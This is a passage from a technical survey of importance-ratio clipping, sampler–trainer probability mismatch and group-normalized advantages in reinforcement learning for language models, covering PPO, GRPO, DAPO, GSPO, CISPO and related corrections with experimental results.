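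A sample at V-trace's cap still affects the policy with a weight of $\bar\rho$, whereas PPO's clip can remove a sample from the update, as masking would. It does so only when the policy has already moved far enough in the desired direction. The clip also doesn't keep the ratio within the limits. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) points out that the term is flat beyond the limit, so it doesn't pull the ratio back. Updates from other samples change the same network and can move the ratio further.

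Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that the initial random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No limit on the ratio | −0.39 |
| Clip, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 0.76 |
| Clip, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 0.82 |
| Clip, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 0.70 |
| Best penalty for moving away from the old policy | 0.74 |

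The version without a limit has a negative average because it did far worse than random on one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah. The test shows that a program needs some limit when it reuses its data. It is weaker evidence for a limit of 0.2, since each score averages only 21 runs.

The value 0.2 nevertheless became standard. The language-model code in the 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still uses it as the default and records how many tokens have a ratio outside the limits. PPO is also still used for games. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), it outperformed action-value methods at a card game with the same computing budget.

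It is less clear that the clip works by limiting importance weights. In PPO, the ratio both multiplies each sample's gradient and triggers the clip. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, tested these two functions separately in GRPO, a variant of PPO for language models that gives every token in an answer the same advantage. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle, with two updates per batch. Training became unstable when they removed the clip and kept the multiplier, but setting the multiplier to 1 made almost no difference as long as the clip stayed. The ratios had little time to drift from 1 over two updates, so the multiplier had little to correct. In this experiment, at least, the clip helped mainly by limiting how far the policy moved. In a GRPO variant with smaller updates, removing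 the clip did no harm within 300 steps.

The same paper describes how the clip has no effect when the program makes only one update per batch, because the ratio is then always 1. GRPO trained this way improved at first and then collapsed within 800 steps. Zhang and colleagues replaced the clip with a rule that uses no ratio and so no division. It discards answers whose tokens have a geometric mean probability above about 0.86. Training with this rule stayed stable with one update per batch. With several updates per batch, it matched GRPO's performance and took about 18% less time.

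### Bad actions with a tiny old probability

The ratio has no upper limit in the last row of the table above, where a bad action has become more likely. Suppose the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.0001, the current policy gives it 0.02, and its advantage is −1. The ratio is 200, so the term is −200, and the sample counts 200 times as much in the policy update as one with the same advantage and a ratio of 1.

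This is unlikely in PPO as Schulman and colleagues designed it, because the ratio starts at 1 and a negative advantage pushes it down. It can happen if updates from other samples raise the action's probability, and it is much more likely if the data come from older policies, so that the ratio is far from 1 at the start. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, faced this problem when they trained an agent for the mobile game *Honor of Kings* on data from many different policies. They added a second cap for negative advantages, a method they called dual-clip PPO:

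$$\max\Bigl(\min\bigl(r A,\; \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\bigr),\; cA\Bigr)$$

The paper sets $c$ to 3, so the term in the example becomes −3 instead of −200. Because −3 is a constant, the sample has no effect on the policy. A sample with a ratio of 2.9 still pushes the action's probability down with a weight of 2.9, but one with a ratio of 3.1 does nothing. Ignoring the sample seems wasteful, since the action is bad and has become far more common. This probably matters little, because the current policy takes the action once in 50 tries, so new data will soon contain it with a ratio near 1.

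The agent beat five professional players in best-of-five matches, losing one game in total, and won 99.81% of 2,100 public matches. These results are weak evidence about the effect of the second cap, because Ye and colleagues tested removing several parts of the network but did not report a run without the cap.

Language-model training has made the gap more important. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) argues that the gap affects PPO less because PPO estimates an advantage for each token, so it rarely gives a useful token a large negative advantage. GRPO gives every token in a bad answer the same negative advantage, including reasonable tokens. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) uses the second cap to train agents that operate websites. Its training is asynchronous, so the policy that collects the data can lag behind the one being trained. Without the cap, a single token that the older policy gave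 a low probability could dominate the update.

### Good actions that rise too slowly

The opposite complaint is that the clip holds back rare actions with a positive advantage. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, an action with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before the clip stops the push. For an action at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the clip never stops the push. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, makes this argument about tokens in language models. Once a rare action's ratio is above 1.2, plain PPO stops pushing its probability up if its advantage is positive, but still pushes it down if its advantage is negative.

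In the DAPO team's first experiments, the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the possible tokens, fell quickly during training. For some prompts, the model's answers became nearly identical. The team calls this *entropy collapse*. The tokens that reached the upper clipping limit had an average probability below 0.2, which fits the explanation that clipping was restricting unusual choices.

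Clip-Higher raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28. If the ratio stopped exactly at the limit in every batch, a token's probability would take 16 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, instead of 22. The lower limit stays at 0.8 because reducing it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens down to zero.

With the higher limit, entropy stayed up and the answers became more varied. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 36% to 38%. That gain is less than one problem out of 30, although the team averaged over 32 attempts at each. They added their changes one after another, so the result does not show what Clip-Higher would do alone. All the changes together raised the score from 30% to 50%, and the largest gain, 8 points, came from discarding prompts on which every answer got the same reward.

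Later experiments support the link between the limits and entropy. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) reports that entropy fell from 0.237 to 0.040 under GRPO with the usual limits. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested 15 combinations of limits on a 3-billion-parameter model. Entropy exploded with a lower limit of 0.9, whatever the upper limit, but not with 0.85. A lower limit close to 1 protects unlikely tokens. At 0.9, the program stops reducing a token's probability once it has fallen by a tenth.

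*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found a similar pattern. Entropy rose throughout training when the lower limit on the ratio was 0.9, but fell rapidly towards zero when the limit was 0.8 or below. Accuracy in mathematics suffered in both cases, so more entropy is not always better. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes a lower limit of 0.88 among its settings as another way to prevent entropy collapse.

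Fixed limits may be too crude to control entropy. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) adjusts the limits during training and according to the token. In its experiments, fixed limits did not steer entropy as planned, and it collapsed again.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against limiting the ratio at all. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and the clip blocks the change, although the probability has risen by only about one percentage point. A fall from 0.95 to 0.77 is a change of 18 percentage points, but its ratio of 0.81 is within the usual limits. *BandPO* (2026) therefore calculates separate limits for each token from a bound on how much the whole distribution may change. With a bound of one percentage point, the token at 0.0001 could reach a ratio of 101, while the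 token at 0.95 would have to stay between about 0.99 and 1.01.

Such limits let the probabilities of rare tokens rise much faster, but they bring back some of the original problem because the ratio also multiplies the gradient in PPO's objective. A token allowed a ratio of 101 can have 101 times the weight of a token with a ratio of 1, unless the program caps that weight separately.

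## Language models whose sampling and training programs disagree

In game-playing agents, the ratio moves away from 1 because the policy in training has had more updates than the copy that plays. With language models, the ratio can differ from 1 even before the first update, because two different programs run the same model. Generating long answers is slow. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* that it took about 70% of the training time in one system with a 32-billion-parameter model. Most systems therefore generate the answers with a fast *inference engine*, such as vLLM, and compute the gradients with a separate training program, such as FSDP or Megatron. Both programs load the same weights but give slightly different probabilities to the same token.

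In an earlier blog post, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that a few tokens had a probability of 1 in the sampling program and 0 in the training program. Training that looks on-policy is therefore off-policy, and the standard correction is again an importance weight:

$$k_t = \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Here $q_t$ is the sampling program's probability of token $t$, given the tokens before it, and $p_t$ is the training program's probability of the same token with the same weights. PPO's ratio instead measures how far the training program's probability has moved since the batch began.

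### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers round the result of every calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. The sampling and training programs make different rounding errors because they use different kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, and split the work differently among processors. These differences build up from layer to layer.

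The number format also matters. Just above 1, the common 16-bit format BF16 has steps of about 0.8%. FP16, which also uses 16 bits, has steps of about 0.1% but covers a narrower range of sizes. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* compares several formats with a 32-bit reference, using identical weights:

| Format of the sampling program | Tokens whose ratio is off by more than 0.05 | Error in the gradient without correction |
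|---|---|---|
| FP16 | almost none | 0.4% |
| BF16 | 11.5–12.8% | 3.1–3.4% |
| FP8 weights | 34.7% | 11.4% |

The last column uses artificial advantages based on each token's rank, so it is only a rough guide to real training. One BF16 version with a different attention routine had an error of 28.2%, so the kernels can affect the error more than the number format does. With FP8 weights, the probability ratios of about one token in ten were already outside PPO's usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 before the first update.

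The differences are larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, in each layer. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts receive the token. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, ran a 24-layer model of this kind in both programs. The experts differed between the programs in an average of 3.7 layers per token and matched in every layer for only 8% of tokens. The spread of the differences in the network's output scores was four times that of an ordinary model. Even for tokens whose experts all matched, the spread was three times that of the ordinary model, perhaps because earlier tokens had gone to different experts.

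Yu and colleagues also explain why unlikely tokens have the most extreme ratios. Numerical errors shift a token's odds, $p/(1-p)$. If the training program's odds are $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the sampling program's, then

$$k_t - 1 = (1 - p_t)(e^{\varepsilon} - 1).$$

Suppose a token's odds are twice as high in the training program as in the sampling program. The ratio of its training probability to its sampling probability is then 1.01 if the sampling probability is $p = 0.99$, and 1.98 if $p = 0.01$. In 12 million tokens from a mixture-of-experts model, the typical shift in the log-odds varied by less than a factor of two between likely and unlikely tokens, but the typical logarithm of the ratio fell from 0.115 for tokens with a probability below 0.5 to 0.00001 for tokens above 0.999.

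### One token and one long answer

Suppose the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.00001 and the training program gives it 0.001. Both probabilities are tiny, but the token's weight is 100. The sampling program would pick this token only about once in 100,000 tries, but a batch of 1,024 answers with 2,000 tokens each contains about two million tokens, so every batch is likely to include a few such cases.

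A long answer can get a huge weight even if none of its tokens is unusual. If all 2,000 tokens have a ratio of 1.005, the weight of the whole answer is $1.005^{2000}$, or about 21,500. The ratios in a real answer lie on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, but the weight can still vary widely. If the logarithms of the ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.03, the second moment of the whole weight is about 6 for 2,000 tokens and about 8,100 for 10,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, an estimate from 10,000 weighted answers would be about as precise as one from a single unweighted answer.

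A program can avoid the product by weighting each token only by its own ratio. This corrects the choice of that token but not the chance of reaching that point in the answer, so the gradient is biased even without a cap. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Precision* that the error from ignoring the mismatch altogether is at most proportional to the square of the answer's length. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* derives tighter bounds, one of which grows only in proportion to the length, but they depend on the largest difference between the two distributions at any token in the answer.

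### Capping or discarding the weight

Yao, Liu and colleagues apply a cap to each token's ratio and call the method *truncated importance sampling*, or TIS. Every token's contribution to the update becomes

$$\min(k_t, C)\, A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ stands for the earlier tokens, and $C$ is often 2. The token with a weight of 100 then has only 2% of the influence it should have.

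In their 2026 talk, Yao and colleagues compare TIS with other ways of handling the mismatch, using a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school arithmetic. Only TIS worked consistently. Uncapped weights amplified the noise in the gradient and made training unstable. Putting the sampling program's probability directly into PPO's denominator makes the clip react to numerical differences before the policy has moved. Many systems instead recompute the old probabilities with the training program. PPO's ratio then starts at exactly 1, which hides the mismatch without removing it, and the policy's entropy could still collapse.

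TIS also improved the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, but made no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose sampling and training programs already agreed fairly well. On the larger model, sampling in an 8-bit format with TIS did as well as sampling in BF16 with TIS, and better than sampling in BF16 without it. Sampling in 8-bit is also faster.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) met the problem while training a 14-billion-parameter model to use tools. Four runs improved for a while and then collapsed as the size of the gradient exploded. Simpler runs with one update per batch failed too, so reusing old data could not be the only cause. Their remedy, *masked importance sampling* or MIS, calculates one weight $\rho$ for the whole answer and discards the answer if the weight is too large:

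$$\rho \cdot \mathbf{1}(\rho \le C), \qquad \rho = \prod_t k_t$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With $C = 2$, the answer with a weight of 21,500 has no effect, and the remaining answers keep their exact weights. This method is biased because the policy learns nothing from answers to which the training program assigns a much higher probability than the sampling program does. Long answers are more likely to be excluded because their weights vary more.

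Zhang, Li and colleagues tested caps and masks on a 4-billion-parameter model that collapsed after about 300 steps without correction. Only the cap on individual tokens prevented the collapse. Most of the other corrections delayed the collapse, but it was more thorough than without them. A mask on individual tokens also failed. These results come from one model and one dataset, with both the cap and the mask set to 2.

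The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses a different mask. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on a large mixture-of-experts model, describes discarding an answer only if its advantage is negative and

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} > \delta.$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $\delta$ is a threshold, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability returned by the sampling program, so the test covers both numerical differences and later updates. Dividing by the length stops long answers from failing the test just for being long. Unlike MIS, this mask removes bad answers that have become much *less* likely, whose importance weights are small. The stated reason is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and mistakes that the current policy would hardly ever make can mislead it. DeepSeek found that the mask improved training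 stability in some otherwise unstable cases.

The same report describes a problem with *top-p sampling*, a method used by many sampling programs that never picks the least likely tokens. The training program still gives those tokens some probability, so the two policies have different sets of possible actions, and no finite weight can correct the mismatch. DeepSeek records which tokens the sampling program excluded and excludes them in training too.

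### One ratio for the whole answer

The Qwen team at Alibaba approached the problem through the length of the answer. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, proposed GSPO, which gives every token in an answer the same ratio:

$$s(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

GSPO's $s$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If all 2,000 tokens have a ratio of 1.005, then $s = 1.005$, whereas the product of the ratios is about 21,500. GSPO applies PPO's clip to $s$, so it keeps or drops the whole answer.

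However, $s$ is no longer an importance weight, so weighting by it does not give the right average for the current policy. An answer that has become 21,500 times more likely counts only 0.5% more than before. In practice, GSPO makes almost no correction for the mismatch and relies on the clip to keep the policy from moving too far.

The limits on $s$ therefore have to be very tight. Zheng, Liu and colleagues used 0.9997 and 1.0004, compared with 0.8 and 1.27 for the token ratios in GRPO. When $s$ is at the upper limit, a 2,000-token answer has become about 2.2 times as likely, and a 10,000-token answer about 55 times. They suggest saving time by taking the old probabilities straight from the sampling program. That works only if numerical errors largely cancel within each answer, because an average ratio of 1.005 from rounding alone would exceed the upper limit.

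In a test on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, GSPO trained stably and reached higher accuracy than GRPO for the same amount of computing, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. After each update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same answer changed, so the token ratios fluctuated wildly. Unlike GSPO, GRPO needed *routing replay* to train properly. This technique records the experts that the old policy used and makes the new policy use them when the program calculates the ratio.

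Zheng, Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO misuses importance sampling because it draws only one token from each next-token distribution, while importance sampling relies on an average over many samples. This argument is weaker than their results. The real problem is that a single sample gives a noisy correction for its token, though the correction is unbiased and a batch averages over a great many tokens.

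In a later paper, the same team is less critical of token ratios. Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025) show that an objective based on token ratios is a first-order approximation to the correct objective for whole answers. The approximation relies on the fact that a product of factors close to 1 is roughly 1 plus the sum of their differences from 1. For 2,000 ratios of 1.00005, the approximation is 1.1 and the true product is 1.105. For 2,000 ratios of 1.005, the approximation is 11 and the true product is about 21,500. The token objective is therefore reasonable only if the programs nearly agree and the sampling weights are nearly up to date.

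### Keeping every token's gradient

The company MiniMax objected that PPO's clip drops rare tokens that may be important. *CISPO*, the method in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), limits the weight and keeps the token:

$$\text{sg}\bigl[\text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\bigr]\, A_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $r_t$ is the current policy's probability of the token divided by the old policy's. The symbol $\text{sg}$, for stop-gradient, means the program treats the clipped weight as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. If a good token has a ratio of 3 and the upper limit is 1.28, PPO ignores the token, while CISPO uses it with a weight of 1.28. CISPO has the same kind of bias as TIS, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this bias as a tradeoff for lower variance without lost gradients. MiniMax reports that CISPO reduced variance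 and stabilized training in its experiments.

CISPO does not stop updating a token's probability once it has changed enough. Zhang, Kim and colleagues found that GRPO runs became unstable without the clip, but those runs kept an uncapped ratio as a multiplier, so they did not test a capped weight like CISPO's.

The textbook also describes a related method, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, which uses no importance weight for answers with positive rewards and limits the weight to between 0 and 1 for answers with negative rewards. This limit keeps a bad answer from counting more than it would without a correction, whereas PPO's clip can give very large weights to bad actions that had a tiny old probability.

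### A cap that depends on the token

A cap of 2 falls mostly on unlikely tokens, because these have the extreme ratios even when the numerical error is ordinary. Yu and colleagues therefore put the cap on the shift in odds. With $\lambda$ as the permitted excess, so that $e^{\varepsilon}$ may be at most $1 + \lambda$, their *calibrated importance sampling*, or CIS, uses the weight

$$\min\bigl(k_t,\; 1 + \lambda\,(1 - p_t)\bigr).$$

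At their setting of $\lambda = 2.3$, the cap is 3.3 for a token with a probability of 0.001, 2.15 at 0.5 and 1.02 at 0.99. The token with a weight of 100 now has a weight of 3.3. CIS allows larger weights than TIS for unlikely tokens and smaller ones for likely tokens. On an untrained model, CIS reduced the gradient's overall bias to 0.0064, from 0.0078 with TIS.

For nearly certain tokens, the cap would be so close to 1 that it would mostly cut off rounding errors in the stored probabilities. The program therefore replaces any value of $1 - p_t$ below 0.005 with 0.005. One model's average accuracy was 34.8% with this floor, 29.0% without it, and 32.2% with a floor of 0.1.

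Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics and tested them on five sets of mathematical problems. These are the average accuracies over three runs, in percent:

| Treatment of the mismatch | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
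| TIS | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Mask on tokens (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Mask on answers (MIS) | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS scored highest on all three models, but it led the runner-up by at most 0.7 points, which is about as large as the variation between runs. IcePop, which discards any token whose ratio falls outside a fixed interval, did nearly as well on the first two models. Even the uncorrected runs ended with higher scores than the starting model, so the table is better evidence about final accuracy than about preventing collapse.

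Some of the variants did collapse. TIS averaged only 8.9% on the first model with its cap lowered to 1.13, and 8.8% with a cap of 1, although a cap of 1 had worked best for V-trace in games. CIS fell to 6.0% when the researchers also raised very small weights. They had expected this to do harm because raising small weights adds bias while barely reducing variance (ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance in a trained model). But the added bias can't fully explain the drop, because a run without correction raises the same weights even further, to 1, and it reached 31.0%. The damage may come from combining the raised weights with a cap on the large ones.

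### Repairing the programs, slowing the training or dropping the ratio

All these corrections limit the effects of the mismatch but leave it in place. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) instead proposes reducing it by running both programs in FP16. FP16 nearly eliminated the differences measured in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, but Yu and colleagues' tests showed little or no gain, perhaps because a more precise format does not force the two programs to choose the same experts.

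To deal with mismatched experts, DeepSeek stores the sampling program's choices of experts and enforces them in training. It found this crucial for stability and has done it since an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3-0324. Replaying the choices takes extra memory and communication, and Zheng, Liu and colleagues warn that it can limit what the model can learn. Yao and colleagues tried to fix vLLM by making it return the true sampling probabilities and use 32-bit numbers in the last layer. This reduced the gap between the two programs' probabilities but did not eliminate it. The gap grew with the length of the answers and with differences in how the two programs divided the work among processors.

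Zhang, Li and colleagues doubt that precision is the root of the problem. Their 4-billion-parameter model collapsed in FP16 much as it had in BF16. The mismatch and the gradient noise grew together during training, but the mismatch stayed small when they cut the learning rate, the size of each training step, to a tenth. They suggest that training moves the weights into regions where small numerical errors have larger effects. They argue on theoretical grounds that smaller steps help because progress shrinks in proportion to the step size, while the damage from noise shrinks with the square of the step size.

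A small learning rate from the start would waste time, so the researchers looked for an early sign of collapse. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 110, well before the collapse. In an 8-billion-parameter model, this happened at around step 90. Their rule multiplies the step number of this surge by 1.8 to set an interval, which was about 200 steps for the smaller model and 160 for the larger. It then halves the learning rate after each interval, down to a tenth of the original rate. Both models trained stably with this rule, and accuracy also improved when the researchers combined it with TIS. An interval of 250 steps only delayed the smaller model's collapse. The factor of 1.8 comes from the same two models used to test it, so it may not suit others.

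The ratio may not be needed at all if something else limits how far the policy moves. Zhang, Kim and colleagues, who found that GRPO trained well without the multiplier as long as it kept the clip, saw the same with DAPO and GSPO. An objective with neither a ratio nor a clip collapsed unless they added a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model. They also explain why their replacement for the clip discards answers made up of nearly certain tokens. If a token's probability $p$ changes by a small amount $\delta$, the distribution as a whole moves by at least about

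$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)},$$

measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The same change in probability moves the policy 25 times as far at $p = 0.99$ as at $p = 0.5$. These experiments used ordinary models with up to 3 billion parameters and a few updates per batch, so the ratios were probably never far from 1. They do not show that a large mixture-of-experts model with an 8-bit sampler could do without a correction.

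The findings about the learning rate and the clip may partly describe the same failure. The runs in *Beyond Precision* made one update per batch and had no penalty for moving away from the original model. PPO's clip has no effect in that setting, where Zhang, Kim and colleagues also saw GRPO collapse. A smaller learning rate limits how far the policy moves, as a working clip would. Neither group tested whether the two findings are connected.

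### Rounding errors and old weights need different corrections

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, offer a reason why results differ so much between studies. They separate rounding errors from *policy lag*, which arises when the sampling program still has old weights. In their experiments, rounding errors stayed about the same size and biased each update by a similar amount. The mismatch from policy lag grew, because each biased update widened the gap that biased the next one.

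A 0.6-billion-parameter model was trained on an arithmetic puzzle for 40 steps. To create a mismatch, the sampling program either used an 8-bit format or kept its initial weights throughout. The model solved 8.2% of test problems before training and 46.5% after training without a mismatch.

| Correction | Accuracy with 8-bit sampler | Accuracy with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
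| PPO's clip | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Token ratio capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Capped ratio and score centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

*Score centering* corrects the update without dividing by the sampled token's probability. When tokens are drawn from the training program's probabilities, the gradient term $\nabla \log \pi$ averages zero over all possible next tokens, so giving them all the same advantage has no effect on average. When another program picks the tokens, the average is no longer zero. A shared positive advantage then pulls the policy towards the sampling program, and a negative one pushes it away, regardless of which token was better. Score centering subtracts this average. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) combines it with capped weights.

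Centering fully corrected the effect of rounding but was not enough when the weights were old. In that case the capped ratio helped more, but only while the two policies were fairly close. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it stopped working at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the actual number of samples. Li and colleagues use that drop as the signal to copy the current weights to the sampling program. PPO's poor result depends on their measuring each ratio from the policy just before the current batch. In other experiments with a different reference point, PPO still worked when the weights were old.

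These results seem to contradict *Beyond Precision*, where the mismatch grew during training. But Li and colleagues deliberately stopped after 40 steps to avoid collapsed models, and the growth in *Beyond Precision* became dramatic at around step 300. Rounding errors could be stable early in training and increase later.

### The same fault in a penalty term

Many training programs add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the KL divergence from the policy to the reference, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over tokens that the policy generates. A common way to estimate it from samples is *K3*. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for the sampled token, K3 is

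$$u - \log u - 1.$$

This estimate is never negative, and it averages to the correct divergence because $u$ averages 1. But the denominator of $u$ is the current policy's probability, and training needs the gradient of the penalty as well as its value. To reduce the penalty, the program changes the parameters in the direction

$$(u - 1)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta.$$

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the reference gives it 0.1, then $u$ is 1,000, and the program pushes the token's probability up with a weight of 999. This weight grows without limit as the policy's probability approaches zero. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes how such updates add noise, which builds up until the model's answers get worse and training becomes unstable.

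DeepSeek's correction multiplies K3 by the importance ratio $r = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$. Since $r$ also depends on the parameters, it adds a term of its own to the gradient, and the two terms containing $u$ cancel. The direction becomes

$$r \log u \;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta.$$

In the example, with $r = 1$, the weight falls from 999 to 6.9. The gradient is now unbiased for each token, given the tokens before it. The division is now by the old policy's probability, so the weight can still be large if $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is tiny and the policy has since changed a lot. DeepSeek also found that some fields, such as mathematics, do well with a weak penalty or none.

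The original K3 gradient is also wrong on average, because it follows the KL divergence from the reference to the policy instead of from the policy to the reference, as *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) points out. In that paper's experiments with diffusion language models, which do not write strictly from left to right, K3 caused severe instability and sudden jumps in the gradient. An alternative called K2, $\frac{1}{2}(\log u)^2$, stayed stable. Its gradient has the weight $\log u$, the same as DeepSeek's correction when $r = 1$.

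Neither repair is exact for whole answers when the data come from another policy. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that an unbiased estimate would need the importance weight of the complete answer, which again has high variance for long answers.

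## Dividing by the spread of scores in a group of answers

The ratios in the previous sections multiply an advantage, and in GRPO that advantage is itself the result of a division. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO trains a second network to predict the average return and uses the prediction as its baseline. GRPO does without this network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and compares their scores $R_1, \dots, R_G$ with each other:

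$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G) + \eta}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the mean of the group's scores, std is their standard deviation, and $\eta$ is a small constant, such as 0.0001, that prevents division by zero.

The subtraction is fairly uncontroversial. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that it lowers the variance and leaves the direction of the average update unchanged. This assumes that an answer's score depends only on that answer. The division puts all prompts on a common scale, so two prompts produce updates of similar size even if the answers to one differ by 50 points and the answers to the other by 0.5. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) say in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that the division also makes training more stable.

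### Why the advantage cannot explode

A standard deviation close to zero does not produce enormous advantages, because an outlier raises its own denominator. Suppose one score is $d$ above the mean. The other $G-1$ scores must then be $d$ below it in total, and their squared distances from the mean add up to at least $d^2/(G-1)$. The variance of the group is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{G}\left(d^2 + \frac{d^2}{G-1}\right) = \frac{d^2}{G-1},$$

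so the advantage is at most $\sqrt{G-1}$. Many programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides the squared distances by $G-1$ instead of $G$, and the limit is then $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$. For a group of 8, the two limits are 2.65 and 2.47. An importance weight has no such limit.

The division does harm by enlarging trivial differences in score until they count as much as large ones. Suppose seven answers score 0.700 and the eighth scores 0.701. The sample standard deviation is 0.00035, and the eighth answer is 0.000875 above the mean, so its advantage is 2.47, the same as a single correct answer would get among seven wrong ones.

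The small constant in the denominator hardly helps. With $\eta = 0.0001$, the advantage of the answer that scored 0.701 is still 1.93. The constant would halve the advantage only if the gap between the scores shrank to about 0.0003. A much larger constant would set an effective floor for the denominator, like the floors used in some agents that learn from rare rewards.

### Right-or-wrong scores

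In mathematics and programming, the score is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the division appears to multiply the update by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores multiplies a prompt's weight by 2 when the model gets it right half of the time, by about 10 at a success rate of 1%, and by about 32 at 0.1%. Very easy prompts get the same large weights as very hard ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, called this a difficulty bias and removed the division. Their variant is known as Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right".

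The formula overstates the problem because the program divides by the standard deviation of the sampled answers' scores, not by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a group of 8 containing both right and wrong answers has a standard deviation between 0.354 (one right or one wrong) and 0.535 (four of each). The weights of two such groups therefore differ by at most a factor of 1.51. This maximum rises to 2.1 for groups of 16 and 4.0 for groups of 64. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong has no effect, because every advantage is zero.

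Bay and Yearick give the exact average update for any group size, which shows how large the bias is in practice. The table lists the weight training gives to a gain of one percentage point in the success rate, relative to the same gain on a prompt with a 50% success rate. Without the division, every weight would be 1.

| Success rate | Weight by the formula | Weight with groups of 8 | Groups of 8 with both right and wrong answers |
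|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 5% | 2.3 | 1.33 | 34% |
| 1% | 5.0 | 1.41 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 15.8 | 1.42 | 0.8% |

With groups of 8, the bias is at most about 42%. As groups grow, the weights approach those of the formula, and GRPO then maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the prompts instead of the average of $p$. This function is steepest when $p$ is near 0 or 1, so gains on very hard and very easy prompts count for more.

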